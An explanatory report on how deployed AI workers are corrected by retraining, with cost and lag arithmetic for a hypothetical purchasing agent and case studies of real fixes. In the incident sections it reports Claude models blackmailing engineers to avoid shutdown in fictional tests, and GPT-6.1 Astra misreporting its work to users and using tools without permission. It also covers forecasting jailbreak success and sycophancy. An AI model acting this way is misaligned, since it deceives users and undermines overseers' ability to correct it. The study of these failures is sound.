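# Costs, lags and capability losses that limit retraining as a way to correct AI workers

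## What it takes to correct an AI worker by training

Corrective retraining is the further training of an AI model, already in use, to remove a behaviour that its users do not want. It matters most to organisations that employ AI workers, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks such as purchasing or bookkeeping with some independence. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that its behaviour depends on. This seems to give an AI worker's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) a remedy that no employer of people has. An employer can instruct, pay, watch or dismiss a purchasing clerk who favours a friend's firm, but cannot remove the favouritism from the clerk's mind. How well retraining works as a remedy for such behaviour in an AI worker depends on what it costs, how long it takes and what else it changes.

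### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent who has different aims and usually knows more about the work. The principal has to leave the agent some discretion, because an agent who must ask about everything saves no time. But an agent with different aims can misuse that discretion. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting "agency costs" into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct, and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same division to AI agents.

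In classical principal-agent theory, the principal takes the agent's aims as given and uses incentives to get the agent to serve the principal anyway. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe incentives as a workaround for principals who have little power to "reprogram" the people they hire. With an AI system, the task is to give the agent suitable goals from the start. They add that the difference is a matter of degree, since parents, managers and military leaders all try to shape what other people want and sometimes succeed.

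An employer who cannot change what a clerk wants can still offer a bonus. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that pay-for-performance schemes do not readily apply to AI agents, because they lack the self-interest that such schemes rely on. It adds that the problem with an AI agent is often competence, whereas with a human agent it is motivation. An employer who finds retraining too slow or too expensive therefore has fewer of the usual alternatives.

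### What "preferences" means for a model

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for preferences, meaning stable tendencies to choose some outcomes over others, which imply nothing about inner experience. Each model had to choose between two tasks and then carry out the one it chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. These tendencies were stronger and more consistent in more capable models. Many had no obvious origin in training. For example, the models showed an aversion to tedious work even though developers often reward models for doing it. A principal who wants to remove a preference may therefore not know what caused it.

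Calling a model's preference "stable" requires a test. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a model whose choice flips when an experimenter relabels or reorders the options is responding to how the question is presented. Several of the 30 models it covers failed this test on some choices between short-term and long-term options. Other choices are much more regular. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes, fitted to some of a model's choices, predicted about 94% of its remaining choices on average across seven models. However, a consistent ranking did not mean that the preferred outcomes worked as incentives.

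The distinction is useful in purchasing. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop, placed eight products on a page in random positions, and asked AI shopping agents to buy one. With everything else equal, three models from that year favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two. An agent like this may have a very stable preference for a particular place on the page without preferring any particular supplier. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

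Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a more general form of that last result in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, which put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models. Answers to subjective questions varied with small changes of wording, but around a centre that explicit instructions often failed to move. Changing the prompt was enough to shift some value dimensions. For the others, Zhang and colleagues changed the models' weights. They recommend choosing, for each dimension, the intervention that works with the fewest resources.

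### How training changes a model

A large language model is a very long calculation that turns a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. Training means repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring how far its output falls short of some standard, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the shortfall. All copies of a model use the same weights, so both successful corrections and mistakes reach every copy.

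Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most data. The model learns language and general knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across tens of trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" for all the training that follows. Developers would not repeat pretraining to change how a model chooses suppliers, so corrective retraining is ordinarily a form of post-training.

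Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by demonstration. The developer (the company that trains the model and holds its weights) collects prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. To correct a purchasing agent, a developer might supply several thousand purchasing situations, each with the order a conscientious buyer would have placed.

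In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from a second model trained on people's comparisons of responses, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many such signals, and that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The balance between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short phase of supervised fine-tuning that teaches formats and tool-use syntax, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning that develops the model's abilities. Beam's developers train one version of the model for long tasks and another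 for alignment, then distil the two into one.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with

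W′ = W + BA.

Suppose W has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, a size found in the 2020 model GPT-3. It then holds about 151 million numbers. If the add-on has a "rank" of four, meaning that B has only four columns and A only four rows, the two together hold 98,304. With this method, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed during training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Subtracting BA restores the original model exactly, so an operator can swap add-ons in and out.

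Whether LoRA corrects a model as well as full fine-tuning, which is more expensive, depends on how much the model has to learn. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of demonstrations but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the add-on it trains. In reinforcement learning it kept up even at rank one, which the article attributes to how little information a reward carries. A run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each yields perhaps 320,000 bits, if each attempt is marked simply right or wrong, while the smallest add-on for the model used had about 3 million adjustable parameters. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, so equal scores do not mean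 that the resulting models are the same. This is a reason to test a wide range of other behavior when a correction is meant to change only one habit.

### Where drift comes from

Drift is a growing gap between what AI workers do and what their principal wants. It can arise when someone updates the model, when the model's surroundings change, or when the principal wants something different.

Updates can shift behaviour abruptly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that a shopping agent using the model bought a substantially different mix of products, and that its bias switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that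 this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The effects of training updates can also build up slowly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless case in detail. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often, because a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with such words. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of the goblin mentions, but the habit spread to responses without it, partly because model-generated text was reused in training. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too. A preference for certain suppliers could spread in the same way and would be harder to spot.

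A model with unchanged weights can also drift. If a supplier changes its ordering system or the format of its price lists, the agent's routine may fail or do something unintended. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' skills, calls this environmental drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes three other mechanisms: old material clutters the text the agent works from, inputs become less like the training data, and the agent's earlier outputs return as inputs, so that small errors compound. Other parties may also adapt on purpose. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite sellers' product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. The targeted product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer model, though only a quarter of the trials showed a significant gain. If sellers repeated this every month, a purchasing agent's environment would steadily worsen.

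Finally, the principal's wishes may change while the agent and its surroundings stay the same. If a distributor decides in June to stop buying from a certain region, its AI workers will still behave in July as it intended in May. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a deployed model as optimising for a static snapshot of preferences while users and the world keep changing. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for training models repeatedly, considers it impractical to rerun the full alignment process for every new regulation or newly discovered failure. It proposes instead to train towards current wishes while penalising departures from behaviour that earlier checks approved. These two aims can conflict, most obviously when the approved behaviour has to change.

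### The purchasing example

Suppose a distributor runs 2,000 copies of one model, and each copy places 50 purchase orders a day, for a total of 100,000 orders. These numbers are invented, but the arrangement is close to existing practice. Companies can now give AI agents a budget and rules and let them buy software on Amazon's cloud marketplace (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). Another new product prepares food distributors' orders and lets staff review each draft (EconoTimes, *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*). The distributor in the example could hardly review every order, because at one minute per order the work would occupy more than 200 people full time.

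The purchasing agents have two faults. The first is that a constant one order in 10,000, or ten orders a day, goes to a supplier for a reason the distributor forbids, such as an endorsement on the supplier's page that suppliers can buy. The second is a slow drift in judgement that adds 10,000 dollars to the daily loss each day, so the agents lose 10,000 dollars on the first day and 300,000 on the thirtieth. Sellers who keep learning to write for AI buyers would be enough to cause this drift.

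A full correction costs 2 million dollars and takes 30 days. The copies share their weights, so one correction covers all 2,000 AI workers at 1,000 dollars each, which looks cheap compared with retraining 2,000 human buyers. But even if the distributor ordered the correction on the day the faults began, its agents would place 300 forbidden orders before the corrected model arrived, and the drift would have cost 4.65 million dollars, more than twice the price of the correction.

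Cost limits the principal's power to correct AI workers, and so does lag, the time from the start of a misbehaviour until corrected workers have replaced the faulty ones. The third limit is capability loss. New training can erase some of what a model learned before, so a purchasing agent might come back honest about suppliers but worse at forecasting demand. This loss is not inevitable, and Zhang and colleagues report that their targeted corrections left general abilities intact. The example also assumes that the distributor can have the model retrained, which depends on who controls the weights. Even if it can, some bad orders will go uncorrected because retraining costs more than they do, some because it comes too late, and some because it would damage work that the distributor values more.

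## From discovered misbehaviour to a redeployed model

The purchasing example assumed that a correction takes 30 days. Training is only one of seven stages between the start of a fault and the day corrected AI workers take over.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Complaints, spot checks, monitoring of live work | A report that something is wrong | Rare faults look like ordinary variation |
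| Reproduction | The report, records of the affected work | A test in which the fault reliably appears | Test conditions differ from live ones |
| Diagnosis | The test, a history of recent changes | A probable cause | Several changes overlap |
| Building data | The cause, examples of good and bad conduct | Training examples or a revised reward | Genuine examples are scarce |
| Training | The data, the model, computing time | A candidate model | Unsuccessful runs need repeating |
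| Evaluation | The candidate, old and new tests | A decision to release or not | The tests must cover far more than the fault |
| Staged release | The approved model | Corrected workers in use | The developer watches each step before the next |

Some of this work can overlap. Once engineers can reproduce a fault, one group can write training examples while another writes the tests for the corrected model. Developers can also try several changes at once, as OpenAI does when it tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. Evaluation can begin during training too. Anthropic's Claude 4 models were the first that the company assessed for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) while training was still going on, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). But the final check has to wait for the finished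 model, because changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. A developer can also train against a symptom before it knows the cause, but the same cause may then produce the symptom again in the next model.

### How much damage fits into the lag

While engineers work through these stages, the agents keep buying. In 30 days the distributor's agents place 3 million orders, and the rare fault affects about 300 of them:

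forbidden orders = orders per day × share at fault × days of lag

If a faster model let the same agents place ten times as many orders, they would place 3,000 forbidden ones in the 30 days. To keep the number at 300, the distributor would have to complete the cycle in three days. The total cost of the slow drift in judgement, by contrast, grows roughly with the square of the lag. A 15-day cycle would halve the number of forbidden orders but cut the loss from drift by about three quarters, from 4.65 million dollars to 1.2 million.

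Faster agents need not do more damage before detection if checking keeps pace. Suppose staff check 500 random orders a day, or one in 200. On average, they find a forbidden order after 20 days, by which time the agents have placed about 200 of them. If the agents speed up tenfold and staff check 5,000 orders a day, staff find the first one after two days, again after about 200 forbidden orders. If staff still check only 500 a day, they find it after 20 days and about 2,000 forbidden orders. This assumes that staff can recognise a forbidden order, but one that an agent placed because of a paid endorsement may look like any other. After detection, the remaining stages take as many days for fast agents as for slow ones.

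### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When an update to GPT-4o caused the model to flatter users, OpenAI could act quickly because it had an earlier version to return to. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The new reward based on user ratings probably contributed to the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

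Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, ran safety tests, and had experienced staff use it in long sessions. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The model did well on the test questions, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. None of the release tests measured flattery, although OpenAI was researching related problems. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

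The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the release began.

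OpenAI then changed how it approves models. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company had used measures of deception mainly to track progress. It now promised to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also began adding tests for flattery, planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some models, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most of these measures add work to evaluation, which makes bad releases less likely but can also delay a correction.

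### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, faults in the software that ran Claude made its answers worse, although the model's weights were sound. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a routing error, corrupted output and a bug in how Claude's next token was chosen. Users saw only the worse answers, so the engineers had to detect, reproduce and diagnose the problems as they would a fault in the weights.

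From 5 August, the routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected some users much more than others. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

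The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August and affected models running on Google's TPU chips. One was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. In the other, new code for choosing the next token exposed an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This error sometimes caused the software to discard the most probable token.

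The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so user reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. The compiler error was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations had run before it or whether debugging tools were switched on.

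Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, dates the routing error from 5 August to 4 September. That is 30 days, the same as the invented lag in the purchasing example, although the repair required no training. The repair reached the last cloud platform on 18 September. Anthropic responded by building more sensitive tests, running them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and improving its debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer who thought the most interesting thing about the incident was the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code.

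### Corrections that needed training

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from training, and OpenAI took months to trace it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include creature words. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

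The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked it to the "Nerdy" personality. The investigators compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher. To find out why other users saw goblins too, the investigators tracked the habit through training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, which suggests that the habit had spread from the Nerdy condition to the other.

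OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The filtering needed some judgement, because mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress that model's mentions of goblins. Even when the cause of a problem is well understood, a correction that misses the start of one training run may have to wait for the next.

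Anthropic's work on blackmail took a similar length of time. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. Anthropic found this kind of behaviour in an alignment assessment while Claude 4 was still in training. The company changed its training data and later its methods, and found that teaching principles together with examples worked better than examples alone. From Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards, Anthropic's models no longer blackmailed anyone in tests, according to The Jerusalem Post. The first Claude 4 models came out in May 2025 and Haiku 4.5 in October, so at least five months passed between discovery and a corrected release. Part of that time may reflect Anthropic's schedule for new models.

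### Which stages take longest

Another set of faults, in the spring of 2026, also had causes outside the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. A bug had made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that a user resumed after more than an hour. Anthropic had also added an instruction to keep answers very short.

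| Fault | Start | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | Return to the previous model | 5 days |
| Claude routing error | 5 August 2025 | Repaired routing | 30 days, or 44 on the last platform |
| Claude corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Reversed the change | 8 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Restored the old setting | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Repaired the code | 15 days |
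| Claude Code, short answers | 16 April 2026 | Removed the instruction | 4 days |
| Claude blackmail in tests | By May 2025 | New training data and methods | At least 5 months |
| GPT goblins | By November 2025 | Changed reward and data | Too late for GPT-5.5, in April 2026 |

When a developer could reverse a change or repair some code, noticing the fault and finding its cause usually took most of the time. The lost-reasoning bug lasted 15 days, and Anthropic spent more than a week of that discovering and confirming the cause. Two unrelated internal experiments had hidden the bug from its staff. With the default reasoning setting, by contrast, Anthropic knew what it had changed. It first tried to make the setting easier to find, and restored the old default only after most users had kept the new one and customers continued to complain.

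Corrections by training took months, but the training runs themselves did not necessarily last that long. With the goblins, much of the delay came between the first and second measurements, when nobody thought the problem urgent, and the rest came from the timing of GPT-5.5. A developer that treated a fault as an emergency could presumably go faster, but it would still have to diagnose the fault before it could be confident of removing the cause.

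AI already helps with diagnosis. OpenAI used Codex to compare the goblin answers with the others, a tedious job for people. Anthropic gave two of its models the code changes that had caused the lost-reasoning bug, along with the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, missed it. This was easier than the original investigation because the engineers already knew which changes to examine. AI can also help developers detect misbehaviour before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour made by simulating the model's deployment on the company's internal Codex traffic.

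In the purchasing example, automated testing could save a lot of time. Testers need about 30,000 orders to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 fault at least once. A person who checks one order a minute would take 500 hours. The distributor's agents could place that many test orders in about seven hours, and another model could check them. This would work only if the test pages resemble suppliers' real pages closely enough to trigger the fault and the checking model can recognise it. Faster testing would not have helped with the goblins in November, because OpenAI already had the numbers and saw no reason to act on them.

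### Speed against evaluation

A fix can be faulty. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally made Claude drop the most probable token. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding the compiler error, which then began to affect users.

Long testing does not always prevent this. Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to keep answers short and saw no decline. After users complained, it ran broader tests while removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. The earlier tests had been too narrow, and running them for longer might not have helped. Developers also tend to test more as they gain experience. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment evaluation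 before its own staff could use it. OpenAI also retested the model against jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round its safeguards, that earlier rounds of testing had found.

Such tests stopped a release in September 2026. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 50 days after news of the cancellation. If GPT-6.1 had been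 meant to correct a fault in GPT-6, users would have lived with that fault for another seven weeks.

Whether to skip evaluation to deploy a fix sooner depends on how much the old fault would cost during the evaluation. Suppose evaluation takes up the last ten of the distributor's 30 days, and a bad fix would spoil one order in 100, at 500 dollars each. If all the agents received the bad fix, it would cost 500,000 dollars a day, or 5 million if the distributor took ten days to find and withdraw it. The slow drift costs 2.55 million dollars in the last ten days of the cycle, so skipping the evaluation would save money on average if the chance of such a bad fix were below about one half. The rare fault produces only 100 forbidden orders in those ten days, costing 50,000 dollars, so the chance would have to be below 1%.

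A staged release is a compromise between the two. If the distributor first gives the corrected model to 100 of its 2,000 agents, a bad fix spoils 50 orders a day instead of 1,000. But those 100 agents place only 5,000 orders a day, so they take six days to place the 30,000 needed to test for the rare fault. Meanwhile, the other 1,900 agents keep working with the old faults.

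## Finding training data for rare and subtle failures

Post-training uses examples or scores, so a developer has to find a failure, recognise it and label it before training can remove it. A rare failure may never appear in the orders that reviewers check, and reviewers may mistake a subtle one for good work. In other cases, they look closely but disagree about whether an order was wrong, or know too little to judge it.

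### Rare failures

If the agents place ten forbidden orders a day, staff who review a random 1% of the distributor's orders see one every ten days on average. Collecting 100 examples would take them 1,000 days, even if they recognised every one, and by then the agents would have placed 10,000 forbidden orders.

Suppose the distributor has an automatic detector that catches 90% of forbidden orders and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Each day it flags nine forbidden orders and about 1,000 good ones, so under 1% of its flags are correct. A developer that trained on the unchecked flags would mostly be punishing good purchases. The detector is still very useful if people check its flags. At a minute per flag, reviewing a day's flags takes about 17 hours and yields nine real examples, so staff would have about 100 examples in 11 days. But such a detector is hard to get, because developers usually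 need examples of the fault to build one.

Rarity also makes it hard to show that a correction has worked. If each order goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n orders in a row are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out a given p with 95% confidence if such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance at that rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

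p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is why a one-in-10,000 fault requires 30,000 test orders. A clean run of 1,000 orders shows only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the rate of the original fault. A correction that made the fault ten times rarer would still fail the 30,000-order test about a quarter of the time, because a single bad order fails the test.

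### Forecasting what a small test misses

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close each input comes to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with a query's "elicitation probability" p, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a probability of one in 1,000 even if the only response anyone has seen was harmless. The method converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the sample. These scores tend to lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, so extending the line predicts the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

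Jones and colleagues tested a straight-line method for forecasting rare failures, using queries that tried to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low more than twice as often. The straight-line method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of five percentage points.

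These forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same mix. They can be badly wrong if real work includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Similarly, if one supplier page in 5,000 carries a paid endorsement, a sample of 1,000 pages will probably contain none, and purchasing agents' scores on ordinary pages may reveal little about how they treat endorsements. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Even with an accurate forecast, a developer still needs examples of the failures to train them away.

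### Subtle failures

A forbidden order may go to a competent supplier at a fair price, so to detect it, reviewers may have to give the agent the same page with and without the endorsement and see whether its choice changes. They need to repeat this test many times because an agent's choices vary anyway, and they won't think to run it unless they already suspect endorsements.

When reviewers judge orders one at a time, agreement between them can be misleading. Two reviewers who each flagged 1% of orders at random would agree on 98% of them, because both would pass nearly everything. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the labelling of errors in medical chatbots' answers. Its annotators were far more likely to mark a passage as error-free than to mark an error, and far more likely to agree when they did. Their labels matched at a moderate to high rate, but a measure that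 allows for how common each label is showed little agreement, even among the medical experts who reviewed the first annotators' work.

### Disputed labels

People also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. The annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of these disagreements came from unclear requests or from taste, such as how long an answer should be, and relatively few involved an error in one of the answers. Developers commonly settle such cases by majority vote. Reward models trained on these comparisons to score answers favoured one answer about as strongly where people disagreed as where they agreed.

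Suppose a supplier has bought an endorsement but also offers the lowest price. One reviewer might reject the order and another might approve it. Adding reviewers would not resolve the disagreement, because the distributor has not decided what its rule means. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators sometimes answer without having a preference, in which case averaging their answers cannot recover one.

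### Judging work beyond the labeller's knowledge

Some orders require knowledge the reviewer lacks, such as whether a cheaper refrigeration part meets a technical standard. An AI assistant can help, but mostly where the person can add something the AI lacks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the AI had found. When people saw the AI's verdict as well, they relied on it too much, and the evidence stopped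 helping once they had more practice.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall gain when people without specialist knowledge used simple forms of AI help. In one study, participants discussed hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong, but made no overall difference. In another, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more promising results and concluded that its participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not.

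Debate between two AI systems can help a less informed judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single AI adviser arguing for one side did not help. Accuracy reached 65.3% when groups of judges took a weighted vote. Random guessing would give 50%, and even with weighted voting more than a third of the labels would be wrong.

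Developers could also divide the work among specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from experts who can each give only part of the answer. This would not help with a fault that none of the specialists recognises.

### How much wrong labels matter

Training can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs and scored them with automatic tests. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a random share of the problems each time the model attempted them. With up to 20% reversed, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within about one percentage point of its usual result, and with 30% reversed it lost about two. The experiments were too small to rule out somewhat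 larger losses. Let A be the push that a correct set of scores gives to the model's behaviour. If a share p of the sets is reversed, the average push is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

When 20% of the labels are wrong, training pushes the model in the right direction with 60% of the strength it would have if every label were correct, and at 50% the push disappears. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested tolerated 30% wrong labels, although tolerance above that level varied widely between models and subjects.

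However, people's mistakes tend to follow patterns, and patterned mistakes do more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database commands and found that 62% needed correction. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. They also checked a dataset behind some earlier claims that models can learn from entirely wrong answers, and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right.

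A rare fault is an extreme case of patterned error. Suppose the distributor's reviewers label 100,000 orders correctly except for the ten forbidden ones, which they all pass. The labels are 99.99% accurate, but p is 1 for the forbidden orders, so the push is −A and training strengthens the fault. A low overall error rate therefore does not show that the distributor's labels can correct this fault.

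Errors in existing datasets are hard to count. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran error-finding software on five public preference datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, though some of those may reflect differences of taste. The usual check on a reward model, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, can also miss the damage from bad labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random and found that swapping 16% was enough to halve one reward model's average margin between good and bad answers, while a larger model needed 33%. The share of pairs ranked correctly barely revealed the problem. With half the labels swapped, which left nothing real to learn, the models' scores tended to follow the length of the answer.

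Developers can clean such data before training. Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods in *Clean First, Align Later*. Removing suspect labels generally worked better than reversing them, and using several AI judges generally worked better than using one. With a rare fault, this approach could delete correct labels. If only one judge in six notices that an endorsement influenced an order, a majority vote will treat the correct label as the mistake.

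### Searching for failures

Developers can try to provoke failures instead of waiting for them. The right method depends on whether the AI fails occasionally on ordinary pages or regularly on rare ones.

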